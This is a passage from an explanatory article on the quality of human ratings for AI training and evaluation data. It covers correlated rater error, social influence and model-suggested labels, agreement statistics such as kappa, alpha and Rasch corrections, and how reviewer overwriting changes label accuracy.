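Here b is the bias that all the raters share, or how far their average score lies from the right value. The spread of individual error, σ, is how far a typical rater's score falls from that average. The correlation between the raters' individual errors, ρ, is 0 if one rater's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they always make the same error.

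The second term is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². If ρ is 0, this reduces to σ²/n, which the developer can make as small as they like by adding raters. If ρ is positive, the term never falls below ρσ². Adding raters has no effect on b².

In an invented example, raters who use their own discretion have no shared bias, a wide spread and little correlation (b = 0, σ = 1, ρ = 0.1). Raters who use a template are more consistent, but the template biases them all in the same direction and they tend to make the same mistakes (b = 0.5, σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5). The last column shows the results with the template's bias removed and everything else unchanged.

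| Raters per item | Discretion | Template | Template without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| No limit | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.13 |

The template does better than the alternative with one or two raters, but does worse with three or more. So a template makes more sense for a project like InstructGPT, where most comparisons had a single rater, than for one that collects five ratings per item.

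If the template adds no bias, it does better than discretion at any number of raters a developer is likely to pay for. Discretion matches it only at 31 raters, and even with an unlimited number its advantage is only 0.025. The case for a template therefore depends mostly on its bias, b. In this example, the template is worth using if b is below about 0.87 with one rater per item, or 0.36 with five.

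b is also the hardest of these quantities to observe. The expected variance between raters on the same item is σ²(1 − ρ), which doesn't contain b. This variance is 0.9 for the raters using discretion and 0.125 for those using the template. A project manager comparing the two panels would see about a seventh as much disagreement among the template raters, and would probably conclude that the template had improved the data.

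Measuring b requires a right answer that doesn't come from the ratings themselves. Gold labels can provide one, but not if their author used the same template or shares its assumptions. For a quality like tone, there may be no right answer. A developer can still give the template to a random half of its raters and let the others answer freely. If the two groups' averages differ by more than chance would explain, at least one group is biased relative to the right answer, and the raters' written reasons may help show which. In the fever case, for example, physicians without the form would write about the missing referral.

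In real projects, b varies with the type of request. The four-box form could be harmless on requests for poems and badly biased on medical emergencies, and an average over the whole dataset would make the bias look small.

### When seeing other people's estimates hurts or helps

Sharing answers can affect every part of the formula. It usually reduces the spread between raters, but it can also make their errors more alike.

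*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes a well-known experiment with 144 students in Zurich, tested in groups of 12. The students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between rounds, they saw either nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question. They earned money for getting close to the truth but not for agreeing with one another.

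When students saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so someone consulting the group would have been more likely to be misled. The students also became more confident. These effects were weaker on easier questions.

A critic, Farrell, pointed out that individuals in the same data became more accurate after seeing others' estimates. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues accepted in *Reply to Farrell* (2011) that individuals can improve but argued that the group may gain nothing. Both sides can be right because a group's squared error equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates, an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem. If everyone moves to the group's average, their average squared error falls and the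 variance disappears, but the group's answer is as wrong as before.

This distinction also matters for a study that seems to contradict Lorenz and colleagues. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) had American students answer 16 questions alone, discuss each one in an online chat for 90 seconds, then answer again. Their second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who worked alone throughout didn't improve on any. But these figures measure individual accuracy. When Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) reanalysed the data in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, they found that the group's average had improved in only 55% of trials.

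The same reanalysis found that the average improved in 72% of trials in the Lorenz experiment. The apparent conflict with the original result comes partly from the choice of average. A few students guessed wildly high, so the plain average of the guesses for Switzerland's population density was 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which such guesses distort much less. It was 132, so by that measure the groups had less room to improve.

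Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, found that exchanging estimates reliably made groups more accurate when everyone had an equal chance to influence others. People who were closer to the truth changed their estimates less, so the others' estimates moved towards theirs.

Open discussion rarely gives everyone equal influence. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) argue in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that a talkative or persuasive person pulls the group towards their own estimate, and that this helps only if they start on the same side of the average as the truth. Suppose five raters give scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10, for an average of 3.6. Any of the four who gave a 2 would pull the group the right way if the right score is 2 but the wrong way if it is 5, and the raters can't tell which is the case.

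Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found a similar dependence when they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence helped when a few first estimates were extremely high, and equal influence worked better when estimates were evenly spread. A dominant rater is probably less useful in labelling, because a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't allow such extreme estimates.

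Pay can add to the pressure to conform. According to *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), when people could see others' answers, their own answers converged on the group's average if they were paid for their own accuracy, and stayed more diverse if they were paid for the group's. Gürçay and colleagues found that individual accuracy improved under both kinds of payment. A data company that shows raters the emerging consensus and ranks them by how often they match it gives them an even more direct reason to conform.

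### Why votes need more protection than scores

Raters who disagree on a choice between A and B cannot compromise on a value in between, as they could with a numerical score. Raters in the majority have little reason to switch, so most of those who change their minds come from the minority, and the majority grows whether or not it is right.

Becker and colleagues ran 60 trials, each with 20 people who answered an either-or factual question before and after seeing how the others had voted. In the 33 groups that started with a correct majority, the share of correct votes rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 that started with a wrong majority, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. In one group, the majority for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%, so anyone who saw only the second vote would have thought the question was fairly clear.

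Discussing numbers first didn't always prevent this. In one earlier experiment that the researchers reanalysed, people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. Their average estimate improved from 435 to 466, but the share who estimated below 600 rose from 74% to 84%, so a vote on whether the meal had fewer than 600 calories would have become less accurate.

Frey and van de Rijt cite other experiments in which revising votes after an independent first round improved group decisions, so letting raters influence one another isn't always harmful. With preference data, though, the developer often wants to know the size of the majority as well as the winner. If three of five physicians prefer A and a fourth switches to A after seeing the tally, the winner is the same but the developer will overestimate how certain physicians are.

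### Suggestions from a model

A label suggested by a model influences raters like the first answer in a sequential review, except that one model can supply that answer for every item and every rater. If five people see the same wrong suggestion, averaging their labels won't remove its influence.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, presented at the Association for Computational Linguistics. In the main experiment, workers read 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labelled each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels in a list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

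| GPT-4 labels that workers also chose | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 workers | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Workers agreed unanimously most often when the labels were already highlighted. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found the suggestions, and they still adopted them.

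The researchers then used the majority labels as the correct answers and calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a list, although its answers were the same. The score of Llama, a model from Meta, rose about as much when Llama supplied the suggestions.

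The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the community. Unassisted workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, which made it the rarest personal reason for getting vaccinated. Workers who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, which tied it for second most common.

None of this shows that the assisted labels were worse. The unassisted workers often disagreed with each other, and someone choosing among 20 themes may forget a few that a suggestion would bring to mind. Workers who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than those who didn't. But even if the suggestions helped, the 0.79 is no longer an independent test of GPT-4, because GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against.

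Using a different company's model for the suggestions may not solve the problem. GPT-4's and Llama's labels matched each other with an F1 score of 0.62, which was closer than either model's labels came to the unassisted workers' labels. If one model supplies the suggestions, the other's score may rise too.

The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers spent about 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. An extra question about how useful the suggestions were may account for part of the difference. Still, the cost table above assumes that checking an answer takes less than half as long as producing one, and this result is a reason to time a few reviewers before relying on that assumption.

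Schroeder and colleagues tested crowdworkers on a subjective task, using models that are now old. They point out that specialists might resist suggestions more. Newer models may make better suggestions, which would reduce the harm from copying them but could make people check them less. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in Hindustan Times, says data vendors increasingly have people check answers drafted by an AI, although she gives no figures.

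A developer that wants raters to benefit from suggestions can collect and lock each rater's own label before showing the suggestion. If the physician then adds a theme she had forgotten, her original and revised labels both remain in the record. Showing no suggestions is safer for items that will be used to test a model.

### Raters who bring their own AI tools

Raters can also consult a chatbot without telling anyone. There is little direct evidence of how often professional raters do this. HelpSteer3 banned the use of language models, and Mercor reported catching some contractors using them, but neither fact shows how common the practice is. A company's count would also miss raters who avoid detection.

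The formula suggests why hidden use could matter even if the chatbot is good. In the earlier example, the five physicians using discretion had a spread of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. If they all start consulting the same chatbot, their spread might fall to 0.8 while the correlation rises to 0.6. Each physician's squared error would then fall from 1.00 to 0.64, but the squared error of their average would rise from 0.28 to 0.44, making the developer's data worse.

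If each item had only one rater, the same chatbot would be a clear improvement, provided it introduced no bias. It would still be a problem in a test set if it were related to the model being tested, for the same reason that GPT-4's score rose in the experiment above.

A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce when raters work at home, and it may also deprive them of a useful reference. A developer can instead collect each rater's unaided answer first, then let raters use a chatbot tool that records the conversation. The developer can also include some items on which popular chatbots are known to make a particular mistake. If many raters make that mistake but a supervised group doesn't, the raters are probably copying chatbot answers.

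### Judging separately, then talking

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give similar advice for organisations in general in *Noise* (2021), a book about unwanted variation in human judgement. They recommend that people write down their own judgements separately before discussing a decision. Otherwise, whoever speaks first or most confidently can sway the rest, and the group loses the benefit of several independent judgements.

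The Delphi method, which dates from the 1960s, turns this into a fixed procedure. As Gürçay and colleagues describe it, people give independent judgements, a moderator shares these anonymously along with the reasons for them, and everyone can then revise their own. Because the judgements are anonymous, a junior physician, for example, doesn't know if she is contradicting the head of her department.

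The advice works best against random individual error. Kahneman and his co-authors separate error into bias and noise, much as the formula above does, and averaging independent judgements reduces only the noise. For example, five physicians who all trained from the same outdated textbook can make the same error without conferring.

Differences between raters aren't always "unwanted". A project that surveys opinion still benefits from separate judgement, which stops popular opinions from crowding out unpopular ones, but the remaining differences aren't noise to be averaged away.

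Collecting judgements independently can also lose information that only one rater noticed. Suppose four of five physicians prefer B, and the fifth prefers A because she alone saw that the baby is two months old. A majority vote would choose B. If the physicians talked for two minutes, she could mention the age, and the others would probably change their answers for a good reason. The developer should deliver the revised answers as its best medical judgement. It should also keep the original four-to-one split, which is evidence of how easily a physician working alone can miss the baby's age.

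## Measuring agreement and reading the result

A four-to-one split describes one item. For a whole dataset, developers usually report inter-rater agreement, which measures how often raters gave the same answer when they judged the same items separately. Different ways of calculating it can give very different results for the same ratings.

### The main statistics

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. Two people who choose between A and B by tossing coins will match on about half of the items.

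Cohen's kappa removes the part that luck would explain:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each kept the same overall proportions of answers but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement equal to chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

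| Statistic | Data it suits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any set of categories, as a first look |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters sorting items into categories |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters using ordered scores, with near misses counting as partial agreement |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters sorting items into categories, with the same number of ratings per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters using categories, ranks or numbers, even with ratings missing |
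| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, such as 1 to 5 for empathy |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With ordered or numerical scores, a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha suits large projects in which each rater sees only a small part of the data. The intraclass correlation, which the study of psychiatrists used, comes in several versions. Some count a constant difference in strictness between raters as disagreement and others ignore it, so a report should name the version used.

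### Two tables of 100 items

Suppose two physicians separately compare 100 pairs of answers:

| | Second physician chose A | Second physician chose B |
|---|---|---|
| First physician chose A | 45 | 15 |
| First physician chose B | 10 | 30 |

Two physicians agree on 75 of 100 pairs. The first chose A 60 times and the second 55 times. By chance, both would choose A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, for a total expected agreement of 51%. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49.

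Now suppose two raters check 100 answers for unsafe advice, which is rare:

| | Second rater: safe | Second rater: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: safe | 90 | 5 |
| First rater: unsafe | 4 | 1 |

Two raters agreed on 91% of the answers they labelled safe or unsafe, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.13. Each rater called about 95% of the answers safe, so they would be expected to agree on 89.6% by chance, just 1.4 percentage points below their actual agreement. Of the 10 answers that at least one rater flagged as unsafe, both flagged only one.

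### The dispute over rare categories

Critics object that kappa depends on how common a category is as well as on how accurately people rate. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half of the answers are unsafe, the raters agree on 86% of answers and kappa is 0.72. If only 2% are unsafe, they agree on 90%, but kappa falls to 0.23.

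The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 that avoids this drop. It assumes that raters guess on only some items, and that they guess less when most of their answers fall into one category. Klein (2018) reviews Gwet's wider framework in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, and suggests that researchers keep choosing kappa despite its well-known weaknesses partly because statistical software offers few alternatives.

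The next table compares the statistics on both examples. The last column adds two raters who each flag 5% of answers at random.

| | Comparisons | Safety flags | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 75% | 91% | 90.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

AC1 doesn't distinguish the real safety raters from the random ones, which is a serious fault in a project meant to find unsafe answers. Kappa's low value is a fair warning that the flags are unreliable. In the 2% example, only about a quarter of the answers a rater flags are really unsafe, although the rater is as good as before. But the critics are right that a low kappa doesn't show that the raters are bad. Kappa is also unstable when flags are this rare. If both raters had flagged one of the answers they both called safe, kappa would have doubled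 to 0.26.

When some categories are rare, reporting agreement separately for each category is clearer. The two safety raters made 11 flags between them and 2 of those fell on the same answer, so their agreement on "unsafe" is 18%, compared with 95% on "safe". To measure agreement on "unsafe" more precisely, the developer can have both raters check an extra batch of answers that are likely to be unsafe, and report that batch separately.

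Low kappa can also come from different thresholds. Kraus and Kroll ran two automated classifiers, meant to block controversial questions, on 7,795 questions. The classifiers gave the same verdict on 87% of them, but kappa was only 0.09. One flagged 87 questions and the other 1,052. Because those totals are so far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.13 even if the stricter classifier had flagged all 87 questions that the lenient one did. It flagged 64 of them. The classifiers therefore differed mainly in how much they blocked, and much less in which questions they treated as the most controversial.

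### Giving the same score and ranking items alike

People also differ in strictness, which educational testers have studied in essay marking. Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) analyses a German exam in which 18 trained raters marked 307 essays on a four-level scale. Raters 13 and 03 both marked 21 of the essays. They gave the same final level to 5, and Rater 03 gave a higher level to the other 16. They still ranked the essays fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.66.

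The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the developer will use the ratings. If the developer trains a model on comparisons, raters need to prefer the same answers, and it doesn't matter if one of them scores both answers lower. If the developer releases a model only when its average score passes 4, a strict panel could block a model that a lenient panel would approve.

Eckes corrects for strictness with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that places essays, criteria and raters on one scale:

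log(chance of a score / chance of the score one step below) = quality − difficulty of the criterion − strictness of the rater − height of the step

The model estimates each rater's strictness from essays scored by more than one rater, then calculates the score each essay would get from a rater of average strictness. In the exam, this correction would have changed the final level of 53 candidates, or 17%.

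*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied a similar model to an older OpenAI dataset, in which fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on four qualities, each from 1 to 7. On the 371 summaries with more than one rater, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. The raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time. Many raters gave a 7 most of the time, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low kappas to this skew. The high scores could mean that the summaries were good or that the raters couldn't tell good ones from very good ones.

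T5 had the highest average score of the AI systems. After correction for rater effects, two systems trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. This shows that rater effects can be large enough to matter, but the new ranking is not necessarily right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model for each system because they couldn't estimate one that included all the systems. The corrected scores may therefore not be fully comparable between systems.

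### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent ratings are. Validity is whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Inter-rater agreement is evidence of reliability only.

Suppose one answer is better in each of the 100 pairs that the physicians compared. On the 25 pairs where they disagreed, one of them must be wrong, so they made at least 25 errors between them, an average error rate of at least 12.5%. Their agreement on the other 75 pairs doesn't show that they were right, because they could both have been wrong on any of them. When questions have right answers, the disagreement rate therefore gives only a lower limit on the raters' errors.

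Eckes gives an example of raters who agreed for an unhelpful reason. Raters 13 and 16 gave the same level to 12 of their 20 shared essays, among the highest rates in the exam, and their scores had a correlation of 0.84. They also turned out to be the two strictest raters on the panel. One candidate was unlucky enough to get both of them and received the second-highest level, although the corrected score would have earned the highest. Eckes calls this the agreement–accuracy paradox. (His correction takes the average rater as its standard, so it can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares. For that, he recommends comparing the panel with benchmark ratings.)

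Trying to raise agreement can lower validity. Eckes notes that raters may settle on superficial features because those are easy to agree on. Raters who judged health answers by counting bullet points would agree almost perfectly, and they would all choose answer B for the parent with the feverish baby.

Low agreement doesn't prove that raters are incompetent. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed partly because they applied different standards.

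### Scoring machines and independent experts

John Michael Linacre, who wrote the Rasch software Facets, asks its users to decide what they want from raters before they choose a statistic. In Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability*, part of the software's manual, he distinguishes "rating machines" from "independent experts". Rating machines should give identical scores to identical work, and Linacre expects them to agree more than 90% of the time. Independent experts should vary somewhat, even when judging the same thing under the same conditions. According to another part of the manual, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, schools usually want essay markers to behave like rating machines, while raters in medicine tend to behave like independent experts.

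For independent experts, Linacre compares observed agreement with the agreement that the Rasch model predicts. In Winsteps' *Table 7 Agreement Statistics*, he works through an example with a three-point scale. Given the quality of the work and each rater's strictness, the model produces these probabilities:

| Score | Rater A | Rater B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
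| 3 | 50% | 20% | 10% |

If the two raters judge independently, they should give the same score 2% + 24% + 10% = 36% of the time. Averaging this percentage over all pairs of raters gives the expected agreement for the panel.

Agreement below the expected level usually means that the raters need training, and agreement slightly above it is normal for trained raters. Agreement far above it is a warning, because the expected level already accounts for the quality of the work and each rater's strictness, so something else must be making the scores match. The raters may have talked, seen one another's scores or felt pressure to conform. In a small dataset that Linacre uses, three senior scientists rated seven junior ones on five traits. When he left out one senior scientist, the other two agreed on 51% of ratings, about twice the predicted 26%.

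Excess agreement also makes results look more precise than they are, because the raters' errors are correlated. In another of Linacre's examples, raters agreed 29.5% of the time when the model predicted 21.6%. By his rule of thumb, the margins of error should be about 17% wider than the software reports.

The warning can appear even when nobody has copied. The model describes each piece of work by a single level of quality, so it can't predict agreement that comes from a specific feature of the work. If every physician notices that answer B leaves out urgent care and marks it down, their scores may match more closely than the model predicts. The developer should check whether the physicians gave similar reasons for their matching scores, and whether they could see one another's work.

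When physicians apply a fixed rubric, 95% agreement may be a reasonable goal. If the developer hired them for their own judgement on difficult cases, it should investigate why they agree so often.

### What to check next

The likely causes of low or high agreement depend on whether raters were asked to give their own views or to apply a written standard.

| Labelling | Agreement | Likely explanations | Next check |
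|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | High | Raters share a view, come from too narrow a group, or influenced one another | Recruit a second group elsewhere and compare |
| Descriptive | Low | Opinions differ, raters are careless, or they have no settled view | Show the same raters some items again; if their answers are stable, keep the split |
| Prescriptive | High | Raters apply the standard well, or share an error that the standard causes | Have experts who haven't seen the guideline judge items on which the raters agreed |
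| Prescriptive | Low | The guideline has a gap, the prompt lacks context, or some raters misapply the rules | Ask each rater which rule she applied, then look for patterns |

Most projects review only disagreements, so the check for high prescriptive agreement is easy to skip. In the fever example, all five physicians who used the four-box form gave B the higher total, so such a project would never review that item.

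Different patterns of disagreement can produce the same kappa, so it also helps to check which raters and prompts the disagreements involve. If one rater disagrees with all the others, the developer should look at that rater's work. If all the raters disagree with one another on the same ten prompts, the prompts or the guideline are more likely to be at fault.

### When the team measures agreement

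Measuring inter-rater agreement requires separate ratings. If a reviewer has seen the first rater's answer, or two raters have discussed an item, the agreement rate partly measures how willing people are to accept someone else's answer.

Measured agreement depends heavily on when it is measured, as the earlier example of physicians who overlook the missing referral one time in five shows. On 100 similar items, two physicians who rate without seeing each other's answers agree on 68. If a reviewer instead sees the first physician's answers and changes 10 of them, their answers match on 90. If the company compares the reviewer's answers with the corrected file, they match on all 100. A seller could describe any of these figures as agreement between two physicians.

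(Kappa for the blind ratings is exactly 0, even though each physician is right 80% of the time. A is the right answer on every item and the slips are random, so the physicians agree no more often than chance predicts. A test made up entirely of one kind of case can't show whether raters can tell cases apart.)

### Meeting a target

Some projects require a minimum level of agreement, such as a kappa above 0.6. Agreement above that level is commonly called "substantial", but the cutoff has no mathematical basis. Teams can reach it by writing a clearer guideline or training raters better, but also in ways that don't improve the judgements at all.

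In the physicians' table, kappa was 0.49. If the team decided that 10 of the 25 split pairs were "unclear" and removed them, leaving 9 splits in one direction and 6 in the other, agreement would rise to 83% and kappa to 0.66. Adding 50 pairs in which one answer is obviously terrible would raise kappa by about the same amount, provided A is the better answer in half of them.

Removing items is sometimes justified. If a prompt doesn't give a child's age, for example, physicians may have no sound basis for choosing. But the removed items are often the ones on which a developer most needs expert judgement, and users will still ask a model trained without them such questions. Kraus and Kroll mention a more careful option, setting difficult items aside in a separate dataset. The seller should also report how many items it removed and the level of agreement before removing them.

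Narrowing the question also raises agreement. Wan and colleagues note that researchers often choose two-way labels for this reason and may lose nuances by doing so. Raters will agree more on "Does the answer mention urgent care?" than on "Is this safe advice for a two-month-old?" But an answer that mentions urgent care only to call it unnecessary would pass the first question even though its advice is unsafe.

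Kappa also varies by chance from sample to sample. With only 100 items, a rough 95% range around a kappa of 0.49 is 0.32 to 0.66, so a team that keeps drawing new samples until one passes will probably get a passing result through luck.

### Expert agreement on GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement for an OpenAI test of work tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing legal documents and engineering designs. For 220 of the tasks, professionals from the relevant occupation compared a human expert's work with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

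| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Human expert with human expert | 70.8% |
| Automated grader with human expert | 65.7% |

These percentages include partial agreement as well as identical verdicts. Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 if they call a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between two verdicts, so if one expert calls a tie and another prefers the model, they get half credit. Somebody who called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The automated grader scored 15.7 points above 50%, about three quarters of the experts' 20.8-point margin.

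Patwardhan and colleagues set aside kappa and alpha as less directly applicable because the verdicts in their study are ordered scores, which is not a strong reason, since weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both handle such scores. A correction for chance would have been useful because agreement was highest for the weakest models. The researchers explain that weak work is easier to tell from human work and less likely to win, but lopsided results also raise chance agreement, as they did with the safety flags. If experts preferred the human's work 90% of the time and never called a tie, two people guessing in those proportions would agree on 82% of comparisons.

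Some of the experts' agreement could also come from recognising the models. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that style may have revealed which model produced the work, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself. Experts could then have agreed because they shared a dislike of AI work, a possibility the paper doesn't test.

An automated grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with one another, so the experts' 70.8% isn't a ceiling. If 80% of experts preferred the first answer in every pair, two experts chosen at random would agree 68% of the time, but a grader that always chose the first answer would agree with a random expert 80% of the time. Such a grader follows the majority, even where the majority is wrong. The GDPval grader fell short of the experts' figure. It agreed with experts less on work by strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan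 and colleagues link this to evidence that models often favour their own answers.

InstructGPT's raters and HealthBench's physicians agreed at broadly similar rates, but the projects used different tasks and measures, so their raters weren't necessarily equally reliable.

### What published studies report

Papers often give readers no agreement figure to interpret. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from major language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, all of which used people to evaluate long or open-ended text from AI models. Only 46% of these papers reported inter-rater agreement. Among those that said they had more than one rater, 51% reported it.

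Other details were often missing. About 30% of the papers explained how disagreements were handled, most often by majority vote, and only about half included the raters' guidelines. Three was the most common number of raters among papers that reported it. Mei and colleagues found that 22% described a procedure for ensuring quality. Some of these procedures kept only the items on which all raters agreed, so agreement on those items was 100% by design.

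Reporting may have improved since the *LongEval* survey (2023), in which 12 of 44 papers (27%) on summarising long texts gave an agreement figure. But the two surveys cover different kinds of papers, so the increase to 46% is only suggestive.

Mei and colleagues point out that an agreement figure may be unnecessary when raters settle their differences through discussion. Their agreement before they talk would still be worth reporting, because it shows how much the final labels depended on the discussion.

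Their own figures have a similar problem. They checked their work by comparing three team members' answers about five papers with the consensus of the two lead authors. In the methods section they report 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions and a kappa of 0.51, but in a sample paragraph offered as a template for other researchers they report 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same check. The team members therefore differed from the lead authors on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the yes-or-no questions. This means the 46% is probably less exact than it looks, though an error of a few points wouldn't change the finding that many papers don't report agreement.

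## Reviewing, correcting and settling disagreements

Agreement figures show how often raters differ, but most datasets still need one answer per item. On many projects, a reviewer supplies that answer after reading a single rater's work. The effect on the data depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do.

### Five powers of a reviewer

Suppose the physician chooses A on the fever question, and a reviewer who adds up the four boxes thinks she should have chosen B. The table lists the powers the reviewer might have, from weakest to strongest.

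| Power | What happens to her choice of A | What she learns if pay or access depends on reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | It stays, with a note beside it | Little, unless somebody counts the notes |
| Score the rater | It stays, but her score falls | To guess what reviewers would choose |
| Return the task | She replaces it herself | To choose B the first time |
| Overwrite the label | The reviewer replaces it, and it survives only if the software keeps a copy | To choose what reviewers leave alone, or to take less care because someone else decides |
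| Remove the rater | It may stay, or the company may discard it and have the item rated again | Nothing, but her colleagues learn not to stand out |

Returning a task to the rater can hide a disagreement more than overwriting the answer does. When a physician chooses A and a reviewer changes it to B, a log may still show that the two disagreed. If the reviewer instead returns the task and the physician makes the change herself, the file shows only that she chose B.

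She has a financial reason to comply. Suppose she earns a fixed fee for each ten-minute task, equivalent to $200 an hour, and nothing for redoing returned tasks. If reviewers return three in ten of her honest answers and each takes another ten minutes to redo, her pay falls to about $154 an hour. She can recover most of the lost pay by choosing whichever answer has the higher total.

The same pressure improves the work of a rater who skims. If reviewers keep returning her tasks because she missed the child's age, she will start looking for it. But she can't tell from a low score alone whether she overlooked something or the reviewer holds a different view, so her safest response in both cases is to copy the reviewer. If the reviewer adds a comment giving a reason, she can tell which it was.

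Removing raters continues the screening process throughout their work, and can exclude dissenting raters along with careless ones. A company can get a similar effect by giving a rater no work instead of dismissing them. *Uber Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarises a press report that Uber's managers decided how many hours its AI-training contractors received, and that some received none. Uber did not respond to requests for comment. The account does not link the hours to review scores, though a rater who suddenly gets no work may well suspect a link.

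### When overwriting improves the labels

Let a be the share of labels that raters get right. Reviewers spoil a share c of the right labels and repair a share f of the wrong ones. Accuracy after review is then:

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a = 0.90, c = 0.08 and f = 0.50. Of 1,000 labels, 900 start out right, and reviewers spoil 72 of them. The other 100 start out wrong, and reviewers repair 50. Accuracy therefore falls from 0.900 to 0.878. A manager who sees only the errors that reviewers caught would think the review was going well.

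Let a be the share of labels that are correct before review, f the share of wrong labels that reviewers fix, and c the share of correct labels that they make wrong. Overwriting labels raises accuracy only if (1 − a)f is greater than ac, or equivalently, if f/c is greater than a/(1 − a). This condition is harder to meet when the original raters are accurate, because reviewers have fewer errors to fix and more correct labels to spoil.

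| Raters' accuracy | Accuracy after review (c = 0.08, f = 0.50) | How many times larger than c must f be? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75.2% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 83.6% | 4 |
| 90% | 87.8% | 9 |
| 95% | 89.9% | 19 |

The same reviewers therefore help a team of beginners and harm a team of experts. The break-even point is f/(c + f), which is about 86% here.

If each extra layer of review has the same two rates, it moves accuracy closer to the break-even point, so it helps only a team that is still below that point. For the raters who started at 60%, a second layer would raise accuracy from 75.2% to 81.6%. For those who started at 90%, it would lower accuracy from 87.8% to 86.9%, and a third layer would lower it to 86.5%. In practice, a senior reviewer may have better rates than a junior one, but a company can't assume this without measuring it.

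The earlier comparison between sequential review and blind double rating assumed that the reviewer never changed a right answer (c = 0), which favoured sequential review.

### Estimating the two rates with a blind audit

To estimate c and f, a developer can draw a random sample of reviewed items, including those the reviewers did not change. Experts then judge the items without seeing the rater's or the reviewer's label. The developer treats the experts' answers as correct and compares both sets of labels with them.

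Suppose the sample has 400 items. The experts agree with the original rater on 360, and reviewers changed 29 of these to a wrong answer, so c is about 0.08. The rater was wrong on the other 40, and reviewers corrected 20 of them, so f is 0.50. The estimate of f is rough because it comes from only 40 items, with a 95% range of about 0.35 to 0.65, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for c.

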